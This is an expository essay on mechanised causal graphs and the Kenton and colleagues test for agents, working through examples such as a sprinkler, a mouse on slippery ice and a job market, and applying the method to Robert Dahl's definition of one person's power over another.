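# Mechanised causal graphs: testing for agents and measuring power over a person

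## Causal graphs, decisions and the idea of power over a person

A mechanised causal graph is a diagram of causes and effects in which each variable has a second node representing the rule that sets its value. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, used such graphs to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would follow a different rule if its actions had different effects. The definition came out of AI safety research, but it bears on an older question in political science, which is what it means for one person to have power over another rather than merely affect them. Explaining the connection requires some causal modelling and a definition from 1957.

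### Setting a variable from outside

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable from the values of its direct causes. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, explains the idea with the example of a lawn and a sprinkler. For now, we assume the sprinkler is automatic.

- Rain: yes with probability 0.3, otherwise no.
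- Sprinkler: on if there is no rain, off if there is.
- Grass: green if it rains or the sprinkler is on, otherwise brown.

The graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second. Here the arrows are rain → sprinkler, rain → grass and sprinkler → grass. Rain is a background (or exogenous) variable, which means that nothing else in the model determines it. All the chance in this model enters through rain. In larger models each variable usually has its own background noise, so its equation has the form V = f(direct causes of V, noise). Once the noise values are fixed, the equations determine all the other variables.

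Under these rules the grass is always green. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is off can be certain that the grass is green, because the sprinkler is only ever off in the rain. But suppose a neighbour shuts off the water at the main, whatever the weather. Causal modellers write this as do(sprinkler = off). The operation replaces the sprinkler's equation with the constant "off" and leaves every other equation alone. This removes the arrow from rain to sprinkler, and the grass is now green with probability 0.3, compared with 1 when someone only observes that the sprinkler is off.

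We can also ask a counterfactual question, which is about what would have happened if we had changed only one thing and kept the background as it actually was. For example, the sprinkler was on and the grass was green. Would the grass have been green if the sprinkler had been off? The sprinkler was on, so it can't have been raining, and the grass would certainly not have been green.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as "breaking the arrows" into a variable. In its example, a gas grill's flame depends on the gas and the igniter until somebody pours in kerosene and lights it with a match. Similarly, in a randomised drug trial, a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer affect who takes it, as they ordinarily would. A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with a new equation rather than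 with a constant, as do() does. Fitting the sprinkler with a timer would be a soft intervention.

All of this assumes an agreed way of measuring and setting each variable, as Kenton and colleagues openly state. That is uncontroversial for a sprinkler, but people might disagree about a variable such as "A threatens B", since it isn't obvious whether a hint counts as a threat.

### Nodes that somebody decides

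If Mr Jones, who wants a green lawn, now works the sprinkler by hand, the situation can be drawn as an influence diagram, which has three kinds of node. The sprinkler becomes a decision node, drawn as a square. Mr Jones cares how green the grass is, so the grass becomes a utility node, drawn as a diamond. Rain remains a chance node, drawn as a circle. The arrow from rain to sprinkler, which modellers draw dotted or dashed, now means that Mr Jones sees the weather before he decides.

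The important change is that the square has no equation. Instead, Mr Jones chooses a decision rule, which specifies what he does for each thing he might observe. An agent's decision rules together make up its policy. To predict his choice, the modeller assumes he is rational, meaning that he chooses a policy with the highest expected utility. Mr Jones therefore turns the sprinkler on when it is dry. When it rains, both actions are equally good, so the assumption of rationality doesn't determine what he does.

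*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally describes a decision node as having no function until an agent selects one. The selected function, or policy, turns the diagram back into an ordinary structural causal model. If Mr Jones's policy is to leave the sprinkler off when it rains, the resulting equations are identical to those of the automatic sprinkler.

With more than one agent, the drawing is a game graph, in which the colour of each square and diamond shows which agent it belongs to. What is best for one agent may depend on what the others do, so the usual assumption is that they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only their own. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, work through a case of deterrence. A state is equally likely to have strong or weak forces, and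 it sends an adversary either an explicit warning or a vague one. The adversary then attacks or holds back. This game has eight Nash equilibria, so here too, assuming rationality narrows the possible policies without settling which ones the agents follow. In one equilibrium, the state sends the explicit warning only when it is strong, and the adversary holds back only when the state is strong, whatever the warning was.

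In that equilibrium, the state's expected payoff is 1 when it sends an explicit warning, but the warning does not cause the peace that accompanies it. If allies forced the state to send one regardless of its strength, its expected payoff would be 0, because half the time the state would be weak, the adversary would attack, and the loss of 1 would cancel the gain from when the state is strong.

That calculation assumes both sides keep the policies they had already chosen, but it could instead let them adapt. In a model with agents, an intervention can come before or after the agents choose their decision rules, a distinction that *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) develops in detail. An object-level intervention sets a variable on one occasion, after the decision rules are fixed, so nobody can adapt. A mechanism intervention changes how a variable gets its value before the agents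 choose their rules, and in a way they can learn of. Suppose someone replaces Mr Jones's lawn with plastic turf. If it happens one afternoon without his knowledge, he will water the plastic, but if he hears of it in time, he will stop watering.

### Dahl's definition

The literature on power has a similar example to the warning that accompanies peace without producing it. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right side of the road. They all do, but most people would think him mentally ill if he insisted that he had the power to make them do it. He then imagined a policeman at an intersection where most traffic goes straight ahead. The policeman orders the traffic to turn, and it turns.

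For Dahl, the cases differ in what the drivers would have done anyway. His "intuitive idea" is that A's power over B depends on how far A can get B to act in ways that B "would not otherwise do". He then expresses this extent as a difference between two probabilities. From here on, A is the party whose power is in question and B is the person A has power over.

Dahl saw that the contrast resembles the one between association and cause, but he deliberately avoided defining power through causation because he thought it would raise epistemological problems that had no generally accepted solution at the time. The do operation doesn't solve all of those problems, but it gives "would not otherwise do" a workable meaning. If we delete the command on the street corner and change nothing else, the drivers still keep right, whereas if we delete the policeman's order, they go straight on.

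He also stipulated ("Let us agree") that power is a relation among people. He grants that people also commonly speak of power over other things, animate and inanimate, and says only that human beings will be enough to keep him busy. His actors can be groups, offices or whole states, as long as they are made up of humans. He gives no argument for this restriction, and his purposes did not require one, because the social theory he had in view was already about people.

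### What an ordinary variable leaves out

Dahl's idea is hard to capture in a causal graph, because an arrow from A's action to B's action doesn't distinguish power over a person from other kinds of causation. Suppose somebody turns up a thermostat and the heating comes on, a doctor taps a patient below the kneecap and the leg kicks, and a manager tells an employee to stay late and the employee stays. In each case, the second event would not otherwise have happened. All three cases have the same graph, and with suitable numbers they have the same equation.

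Dahl's stipulation excludes the thermostat but not the knee reflex, because the doctor and the patient are both people. A reflex doesn't seem to be something the patient *does*, but excluding it for that reason makes the whole definition depend on the word "do", and nothing in an equation of the form B = f(A, noise) corresponds to that word. Being human can't be the criterion either. Kenton and colleagues remark that humans may be almost perfect agents in some settings and "manipulable like tools in others", so the criterion has to apply to B in a particular relation.

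Modellers often draw people as ordinary variables, and often for good reasons. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommendation system chooses posts, the posts affect a user's opinion, and the posts and opinion together affect the user's clicks. The graph shows the choice of posts as a decision and the user's opinion as a round node, like the rain. A round node is enough here because Everitt and colleagues are studying the system's incentives.

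*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) models the same attacker in two ways. A state is choosing among measures to discourage a cyberattack on its infrastructure. In the first model, the attacker is a random variable with an estimated probability of being dissuaded by each measure. In the second, the attacker is a player with costs and payoffs. A defender who only wants the best measure for the money may need nothing more than the probabilities. But changing the type of node that represents the attacker doesn't change whether the attacker makes choices.

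Drawing B as a square marks it as a decision. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Why did they do that?*, argue that causal reasoning alone can't explain a choice, because one also has to know which alternatives the person had and which outcomes they preferred. They retell the story of Eve and the serpent, whose words lowered Eve's estimate of the chance that God would find out and increased her liking for the fruit, so she chose to eat. The serpent influenced Eve through what she believed and wanted, and a knee has no beliefs or wants to influence. This explains what the square means, but not whether B should be one. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often just assume the answer.

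In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that influence diagrams with a single agent presume the agent's behaviour to be "uncaused", in the sense that other agents' decisions have no bearing on its utility. If so, such a diagram is poorly suited to representing power, since B's action has to be both B's own decision and something that A brought about. "Uncaused" seems too strong even for the single-agent case, given that Mr Jones responds to the rain. Diagrams with several agents allow A's action to affect B's decision directly. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that, but answer that such models become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious worry for large systems, but a small one for two people and a yes-or-no request. Their broader thesis, that attributing goals to a system only ever measures how well a formal model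 fits it, is harder to dismiss. An experiment that could show the modeller's choice of shape to be wrong would at least partly answer it.

Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would set a different price if its customers were more or less sensitive to price and the firm knew it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

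The same contrast separates Mr Jones from the automatic sprinkler, though their equations were identical. He changes his rule when told about the plastic turf, while the sprinkler goes on watering. The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require knowing beforehand who the decision-makers are or what they want. How much it can show depends on how freely one may guess at what they want. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which defines an agent by its rational response to a given utility, concedes that if any utility function is allowed, anything with a rule can pass for an agent.

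In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), their summary for general readers, Kenton and colleagues therefore start with experiments on the system and use the results to draw the mechanised causal graph. They then identify which nodes are decisions and which are utilities, and draw the game graph last. Starting with the game graph would mean assuming that B chooses. We need to establish that B's node is a decision before we can measure A's power over B, or address the harder question of whether B could still have refused, given what A did.

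## Drawing the graph: a mechanism node for every variable

The formal version of a mechanised causal graph is a mechanised structural causal model. Kenton and colleagues define this as a structural causal model whose variables divide into two sets of equal size. One set contains the object-level variables, such as rain, sprinkler and grass, and the other contains their mechanism nodes, written with a tilde. Each object-level variable V has exactly one mechanism node, Ṽ, as a direct cause, and Ṽ specifies how V depends on the other object-level variables. The equation for V becomes V = f(object-level causes of V, Ṽ, noise).

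*Causality in the human niche* (2025) explains that in an ordinary causal model, the mechanism is the function itself. Turning it into a node lets us ask what would change it.

Take Mr Jones again, and suppose that he gains 1 from green grass, gains nothing from brown grass and pays 0.1 whenever he waters. His three mechanism nodes are:

- R̃, the chance of rain, which is 0.3.
- S̃, his decision rule, which is to water when it is dry and not when it rains.
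- G̃, the way the colour of the grass depends on rain and watering. Real grass needs one or the other, while plastic is green regardless.

The graph now has three kinds of arrow. Object-level arrows, such as sprinkler → grass, were already there. Functional arrows run from each mechanism node to its own variable, such as S̃ → sprinkler. Mechanism arrows run from one mechanism node to another, and here there is only one, G̃ → S̃, because Mr Jones stops watering if he learns that the turf is plastic. There is no arrow R̃ → S̃ because he sees the weather before he acts, so his best rule is the same whether it rains on 30% or 90% of days. If he had to set the sprinkler the night before, the graph would need that arrow, because he would water at a 30% chance of rain, for an expected payoff of 0.9 rather than 0.3, but not at a 95% chance.

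The automatic sprinkler has the same object-level graph but no mechanism arrows.

The object-level part of the graph can't contain cycles, because a cycle would mean that an event helped to cause itself. But mechanism nodes can form cycles, because two people's rules may each depend on the other's. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* uses the example of a job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm decides whether to hire the worker, knowing only whether they have a degree. The worker's best rule depends on whom the firm hires, and the firm's best rule depends on which workers get degrees, so the mechanism arrows run both ways, even though the degree comes before the job offer on each occasion.

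Equations that form a cycle may have one solution, several or none. Kenton and colleagues assume there is exactly one, even after an intervention, which keeps the mathematics simple. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* instead links each decision rule to the other mechanisms by a "rationality relation", which lists all the rules the agent might choose given those mechanisms. A causal question then has a set of answers, one for each equilibrium. This seems better for modelling relations between people, since even the small deterrence game had eight equilibria.

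### Where the idea came from

In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid attached a parameter node to each variable in a causal graph. According to Kenton and colleagues, he acknowledged that these nodes could be linked but did not study the links. Parameter nodes without links are enough to represent interventions on a system that contains no agents. Dawid's *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024) surveys several ways of reading a causal graph and suggests that the cleanest includes a related kind of node, which indicates interventions.

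The arrows between rules came from game theory. Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, introduced the kind of diagram that game graphs build on. They called one decision strategically relevant to another if somebody choosing the best rule for the second needs to consider the rule for the first. Drawing an arrow for each such pair produces a relevance graph, which contains only decision rules. They wanted to represent and solve games efficiently, not to model causes.

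*Reasoning about Causality in Games* combined the two ideas. Its graphs have a mechanism node for every variable, including chance and utility variables, with arrows into the decision rules from whatever is relevant to them. The modeller still has to label the decision and utility variables at the start. Kenton and colleagues, who worked from this framework before its publication, dropped those labels because their method was meant to discover which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

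More recent work has loosened some of the assumptions. The 2023 framework assumes that all agents know the values of the chance and utility mechanisms, which is a strong assumption when the agents are people. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, address games in which the agents have different beliefs about the game and about one another's beliefs. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* gives the mechanism nodes a separate causal model and treats a utility as a function of the variables rather than as a node. Most of this work is theoretical, and Vonk and colleagues observed in 2025 that practical applications of causal games remained limited.

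### Changing one occasion, or changing the rule

Object-level and mechanism interventions involve the same calculations in a different order. For an object-level intervention, we first find the decision rules the agents choose. We then set the variable, cut the arrows into it, and work out the consequences with those rules unchanged. For a mechanism intervention, we first change the mechanism node, then find the decision rules the agents choose in response, and then work out the consequences.

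The order can matter a lot. In the job market, half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A worker gains 5 by getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working applicant, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. In one equilibrium, every worker goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. Now suppose a lottery sends a random half of the workers to university.

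If the firm has already fixed its rule, the workers who miss out get no job, and the average worker's payoff is ½ × (5 − 1.5) = 1.75. If the firm learns of the lottery before fixing its rule, it can see that whether a worker has a degree is no evidence of temperament, so it has reason to treat everyone alike. Its average payoff per worker is 0.5 if it hires everybody and −0.5 if it rejects everybody, so it hires everybody. The average worker then gets 5 − 0.75 = 4.25, the figure *Reasoning about Causality in Games* gives for this case.

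Kenton and colleagues make the distinction more concrete by imagining that the situation repeats and that the agent learns only from earlier rounds. In their main example, a mouse looks for cheese on slippery ice. A mechanism intervention changes the ice in every round, so the mouse can adapt. An object-level intervention changes where the mouse ends up in a single round, after its learning has settled, so the mouse can't adapt to it. To measure a mechanism, we watch many rounds after learning has settled and record how often each outcome occurs, though complete precision would require infinitely many rounds.

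They also derive a mechanism arrow from repetition, using a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options (like the arms of several slot machines) and receives a reward each time.

1. Draw two rounds, each with a choice, a reward and a mechanism node for both. The program's policy in round two depends on its choice and reward in round one.
2. Remove the choice and reward of round one from the drawing. The mechanism behind the first reward used to affect the later policy through that reward, and now has a direct arrow to it.
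3. Merge the two copies of each mechanism node. Observing the merged policy node means observing the policy in round two, while intervening on it means setting the policy in both rounds.

This leaves one choice, one reward, their mechanism nodes, and an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy. The arrow summarises learning over time, which also makes cycles easier to understand. The firm's hiring rule this year depends on what workers did last year, and the workers' rule next year will depend on the firm's.

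With a person, we can often skip the repetition. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a human in ordinary language that an action now has different consequences. For example, an employee can learn from an email that leaving early now costs an hour's wages, rather than by losing pay twenty times.

However, an email works only through what the employee believes. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, study interventions that only some agents know about. Earlier work on causal games assumed that either every agent could adapt to a change or none could. Mishra and colleagues prove that any intervention breaks down into four basic operations: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism node, adding an object-level variable and removing one. A modeller can represent any pattern of which agents know about which interventions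 by performing these operations in the right order and letting each agent choose a policy at the right point.

One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Somebody tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. This might be true, or somebody might make the change, let Alice choose her policy, and then reverse it before Bob chooses his. Alice reasons the same way in both cases. She now thinks there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate, while Bob defects as before. If she picks between cooperating and defecting at random, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5.

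So a mechanism intervention by announcement changes what a person believes the consequences are, but may not change the consequences. An experimenter can therefore study how B would respond to a penalty without anyone imposing it, though lying to B raises ethical questions. But if B doesn't believe the announcement, B's failure to adapt is not evidence that B's behaviour is fixed.

Mishra and colleagues also represent commitment as an intervention on a decision rule. In a game they borrow, the first player earns 2 in the only equilibrium. If that player commits beforehand to an action that would otherwise always be the worse choice, the other player responds differently and the first player earns 3. Many threats and promises work like this. A adopts a rule, such as "I will dock your pay if you leave early", and tells B about it, and B's rule changes in response. In the graph, A influences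 B through the arrow Ã → B̃ as well as through any actions A later takes.

### Independent mechanisms

Arrows between mechanisms conflict with a common assumption in causal modelling, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The classic example is altitude and temperature. Countries differ in how mountainous they are, but the same physical law relates altitude to temperature in all of them. Flattening the Alps would make Switzerland warmer without changing that law, and knowing the law gives no information about how mountainous Switzerland is.

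Mr Jones violates both parts of the principle. Laying plastic turf changes his decision rule, and a neighbour who notices that he has stopped watering in dry weather has some reason to suspect that the turf is plastic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for an agent's decision rule and for any mechanism strategically relevant to such a rule. They keep a weaker version, in which only a decision can have an incoming terminal edge (an arrow that marks what the agent values for its own sake).

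They say the full principle is likely to fail for sociological data, but researchers still use it there. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which has applications to social surveys, compares data from several domains. It assumes that a separate coin flip determines whether each mechanism changes in a domain, biased by that mechanism's instability, which ranges from 0 if it never changes to 1 if it changes in every new domain. Suppose the domains were countries and one of them introduced a heavy fine for not voting. The fine would change the mechanism that connects staying at home with losing money, and probably also people's rule for whether to vote, so the two changes would not be independent. The assumption could still be a reasonable approximation for a survey whose variables are mostly background traits, such as age, but it's a poor one for studying power,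 where B's rule is supposed to respond to A's.

### Choosing the variables

The modeller has to supply the variables before the method can find the arrows between them. Kenton and colleagues give four conditions for choosing the variables, which we can apply to a manager, A, who wants an employee, B, to stay late.

- A variable should represent something we are concerned with, either because an agent can use it to influence things or because it is valuable in itself. A's request and B's free evening both qualify.
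- It should be clear how to measure and set both the variable and its mechanism, which rules out "A threatens B" until we settle what counts as a threat.
- The variable's values should cover every possibility and should not overlap. "B agrees or B refuses" leaves out the employee who says nothing and goes home.
- No value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. "B obeys A's order" fails if "A gives an order" is also in the graph, because B can't obey an order that A never gave. "B stays late" is fine, since B might do so unasked.

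The last condition is easy to break when modelling power, because words like "obeys", "resists" and "gives in" already assume that A has done something. Dahl's definition depends on what B would otherwise do, so we need a description of B's action that also makes sense when A does nothing. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* also avoids utility nodes to keep its variables logically independent. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, their utilities are logically dependent, and drawing them as separate nodes would misrepresent that dependence as causal.

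Leaving out a variable can change which of the remaining ones are identified as decisions, and the level of detail might too. If B is a department of thirty people, which Dahl's definition allows, we could draw thirty decisions or one. Kenton and colleagues warn in the paper that this choice may affect whether the method finds any agents. In a later online discussion, Kenton was more optimistic and expected some agency to remain in a coarser description, though the number of agents and the variables identified as decisions might change. Kenton had no results on this at the time. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* has since proved that non-trivial agency (roughly, behaviour that varies with the circumstances) cannot emerge only at the coarser level. So if nobody in the department ever adapts, drawing it as a single node shouldn't turn it into an agent. The result doesn't tell us which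 level to use when several members do adapt.

A common mistake is to draw a policy as an object-level variable. Kenton and colleagues found this in a diagram by Langlois and Everitt (2021) of agents whose actions a human can override, where an information arrow ran from the override to the agent's policy. The agent sees only the current state of its environment, though its policy can adapt to how the overriding generally works. A reader could easily take the arrow to mean that the agent also sees, on each occasion, whether the human has overridden it. Kenton and colleagues therefore moved the policy to a mechanism node and drew the arrow from the override's mechanism. The same confusion can arise with people. An employee who knows that her manager reverses most of her decisions may stop making bold ones, even if she doesn't know whether the manager has reversed today's.

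### Carey's objection

The hardest modelling choice may be how to divide a system into variables and mechanisms. Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, raised this problem in a comment on a summary that Kenton and colleagues posted to the AI Alignment Forum. He agreed that the definition works well on a diagram already divided into object-level and mechanism nodes, but a physical system doesn't come with this division. To apply the definition to a physical system, we would need to know what counts as a policy, and which of the things that shape the policy count as representations of the agent's influence on the world. Carey argued that they can only be representations, because an action can't retroactively change the policy that produced it.

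Carey doubted that there are objectively right answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's beliefs about the battle have to be. In Carey's view, the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to identify them.

Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the formalism relies on the division, but said the bandit construction provides a natural one, starting only from the object-level variables of a repeated game. Everitt said the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects its designers' decisions. Everitt distinguished such cases from "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. Humans qualify because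 we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and the ant probably doesn't. Everitt described these ideas as half-developed.

This answers the first part of the objection well when a situation repeats, because a policy is then just the stable pattern connecting what somebody observes with what they do, and we don't have to locate it in their brain. It answers the part about representations less well, because a mechanism arrow shows that a rule responds to a change, but not how the agent represents that change. It also helps less when A threatens B only once, since there are no earlier rounds from which to infer B's rule. The modeller then has to tell B about different possible consequences and see what B does, or rely on a thought experiment, where the answer depends on the modeller's own view of B.

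## Running the test for agents

Kenton and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a mouse on slippery ice, where it is fairly clear how to divide up the system. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

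The model's three object-level variables are the mouse's choice D, its position X, and U, which records whether it gets the cheese. The object-level arrows are D → X → U. The mechanism nodes are the mouse's decision rule D̃, the iciness X̃ (the value of p) and the cheese distribution Ũ (the value of q). We know that D is the decision, but the test must identify it from experiments.

If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right (probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or by slipping when the cheese is on the left (probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). So the mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left. The table gives the same calculation for other values of p and q.

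| p (goes where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Finds cheese if it chooses right | Finds cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

Moving most of the cheese to the left makes left the best choice. So does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, but doing both makes right the best choice again. In general, choosing right beats choosing left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so right is better when p and q are both above 0.5 or both below it.

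The last two rows show how an experimenter could miss the agent. If q only falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the mouse should keep going right, and the experimenter could wrongly infer that it doesn't care where the cheese is. If p is 0.5, the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up, so it has no reason to respond to any change in q. Moving q well past the threshold also helps. At q = 0.4 the best choice is left, but only by 0.55 to 0.45, and telling these apart takes nearly twenty times as many trials as telling 0.70 from 0.30. A mouse that learns by trial and error might not adapt before the experimenter stops watching.

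### Finding the arrows

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm produces the mechanised causal graph from the results of interventions. It goes through every ordered pair of nodes, treating object-level variables and mechanism nodes alike.

1. Pick a possible cause W and a possible effect V.
2. Fix every other variable at some value.
3. Set W to one value and then to another, and compare the distribution of V.
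4. If the distribution differs, draw the arrow W → V. If it doesn't, fix the other variables at different values and try again, until there are no combinations left.

They call this "leave-one-out" because V is the only variable the experimenter leaves unfixed. Fixing the others ensures that the arrows represent direct effects. For example, changing the mouse's decision rule changes how often it gets the cheese, but only through its choice and position. Once the experimenter fixes those, the effect disappears, so the graph has no arrow D̃ → U. The procedure also works when mechanism nodes form a cycle, because fixing everything except V breaks the cycle.

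The mouse's six variables make 30 ordered pairs, and seven get an arrow. Two arrows connect object-level variables, three go from a mechanism node to its own variable, and the remaining two are X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃. The algorithm then checks that each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism node pointing to it, and that no object-level variable points to a mechanism node. If either check fails, it returns an error. This would happen if the mouse revised its rule mid-round after finding no cheese, because that would add an arrow U → D̃.

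The test could take many experiments. In the online discussion of the summary by Kenton and colleagues, a reader asked how much computation the algorithm would need. Kenton hadn't considered this in detail, but thought the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, from 30 for the mouse to 380 for a system with ten object-level variables. But the algorithm may also have to test each pair under every setting of the other variables, and the number of settings grows exponentially. Even if every variable and mechanism node had only two possible values, the mouse could require 6 × 2⁵ = 192 different experiments, and the system with ten object-level variables could require 20 × 2¹⁹, or about ten million.

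There are faster methods, but they need stronger assumptions. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, proved that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all the causal relations among N variables if each experiment can randomise many variables at once. Randomising one variable at a time takes N − 1 experiments, so for 64 variables it takes 63 experiments instead of 7. Each experiment is a whole randomised trial with many runs, so these numbers aren't comparable with the ten million above. The result assumes no cycles, hidden variables or sample selection bias. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such a method for the object-level arrows, which never form cycles.

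The arrows between mechanisms are harder to find. Mokhtarian and Salehkaleybar (2022), in *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models*, explain that when a graph has cycles, intervening on a variable may not reveal the direction of every arrow touching it. Their method works with or without cycles and, in the worst case, uses close to the fewest experiments possible. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) instead uses earlier results to choose each experiment, aiming to rule out as many of the remaining candidate graphs as possible. It notes that little work has yet been done on designing experiments for graphs with cycles.

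Everitt replied in the same online discussion that it is "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms exist, because the work is mainly meant to clarify concepts. This seems fair for a small model of two people, where common sense rules out most of the arrows, such as one from an employee's decision rule to the weather. It is less reassuring for anyone hoping to discover agents in a large system they don't already understand.

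### What the mouse values for its own sake

So far, the graph shows that the mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese. It doesn't show that the mouse wants the cheese and cares which square it ends up in only because that affects whether it gets the cheese. To test this, the experimenter cuts some of the object-level arrows and checks whether the mouse still adapts.

Kenton and colleagues cut these arrows with a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. In symbols, Pr(V | causes of V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = Pr(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ)). For example, a conveyor belt might carry the mouse to the right three times out of four, whichever way the mouse tried to go. This must be a mechanism intervention so that the mouse can learn about the belt.

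A mechanism arrow W̃ → Ṽ is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter stops W from affecting the variables directly downstream of it. A response under at least one way of cutting those arrows is enough.
2. Ṽ does not respond to W̃ after the experimenter stops V from affecting the variables directly downstream of it. This has to hold for every way of cutting those arrows.

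To test whether the arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule, X̃ → D̃, is terminal, the experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese by feeding the mouse half the time, wherever it ends up. Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 used to make the mouse switch sides, but now both choices bring cheese with probability 0.5, so it has no reason to switch. The arrow isn't terminal, because the ice only mattered to the mouse while the mouse's position affected its chance of getting cheese.

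The next arrow to test runs from the cheese distribution to the mouse's rule, Ũ → D̃. Nothing in the graph is downstream of getting the cheese, so there is nothing to cut there, and the mouse still switches sides when q falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The experimenter then turns on the belt, which cuts the link from the mouse's choice to its position. Whichever way the mouse tries to go, it now finds the cheese with probability 0.70 when q is 0.9 and 0.30 when q is 0.1. It has no reason to change its rule when q changes, so the arrow is terminal.

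Cutting choice off from position excludes systems that respond to a change regardless of what their response brings about. For example, a wind-up toy mouse could have its steering wired to the switch that moves the cheese, so that it turns left when the cheese moves left. Its steering responds to Ũ just as the real mouse's rule does, but the toy would still turn left even if the belt made its direction irrelevant, so the arrow is not terminal.

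We can make similar cuts with people. Suppose an employee stays late, which earns the manager's approval, and approval leads to promotion. To test whether the employee values approval for its own sake, the company first announces that promotions will depend only on seniority. The manager then announces that staying late will no longer earn approval. If the employee responds to the manager's announcement by going home on time, approval itself seems to matter to them, or it leads to something the model leaves out. An employee who wanted approval only for the sake of promotion would have lost their reason to stay late after the company's announcement, so they would have no reason to respond to the manager's.

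### Reading off decisions, utilities and agents

The second algorithm turns the mechanised causal graph into a game graph. For every terminal edge W̃ → Ṽ, it marks V as a decision (a square) and W as a utility (a diamond). Every other variable is a chance variable (a circle). The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, Ũ → D̃, so the choice D is a decision, the cheese U is a utility, and position is a chance variable.

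If there are several agents, the algorithm also has to identify which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent. It uses only the terminal edges, ignores their direction, and gives the same colour to all the variables whose mechanism nodes they connect.

A story from Koller and Milch makes a good example. Alice is thinking of building a patio, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks her view of the ocean. She decides whether to poison the tree, which might make it sick. Bob sees whether the tree is sick, but not whether Alice poisoned it, and decides whether to pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build the patio. She knows whether a doctor came, but can't observe the tree's health directly.

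If we give Alice and Bob one utility node each, terminal edges run from Alice's utility mechanism to her rules for poisoning the tree and building the patio, so both decisions get the same colour as her utility. Another terminal edge runs from Bob's utility mechanism to his rule for calling the doctor, so that decision and his utility get a second colour.

The first algorithm draws no edge from Bob's utility mechanism to Alice's rules, because it tests for a direct effect by fixing every other mechanism, including Bob's rule. If Bob's rule could change, a tree more precious to him would make him quicker to call a doctor, and poisoning it would be less likely to work. With his rule fixed, how much he likes his tree makes no difference to Alice. Without that edge, the algorithm treats the two neighbours as separate agents.

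### From the game graph back to the mechanisms

The third algorithm goes in the other direction, starting with a game graph. It adds a mechanism node for each variable, then works out the mechanism arrows from the graph, without experiments, by checking which mechanisms are strategically relevant to each decision. A mechanism is strategically relevant if the decision-maker might need to know it to choose well.

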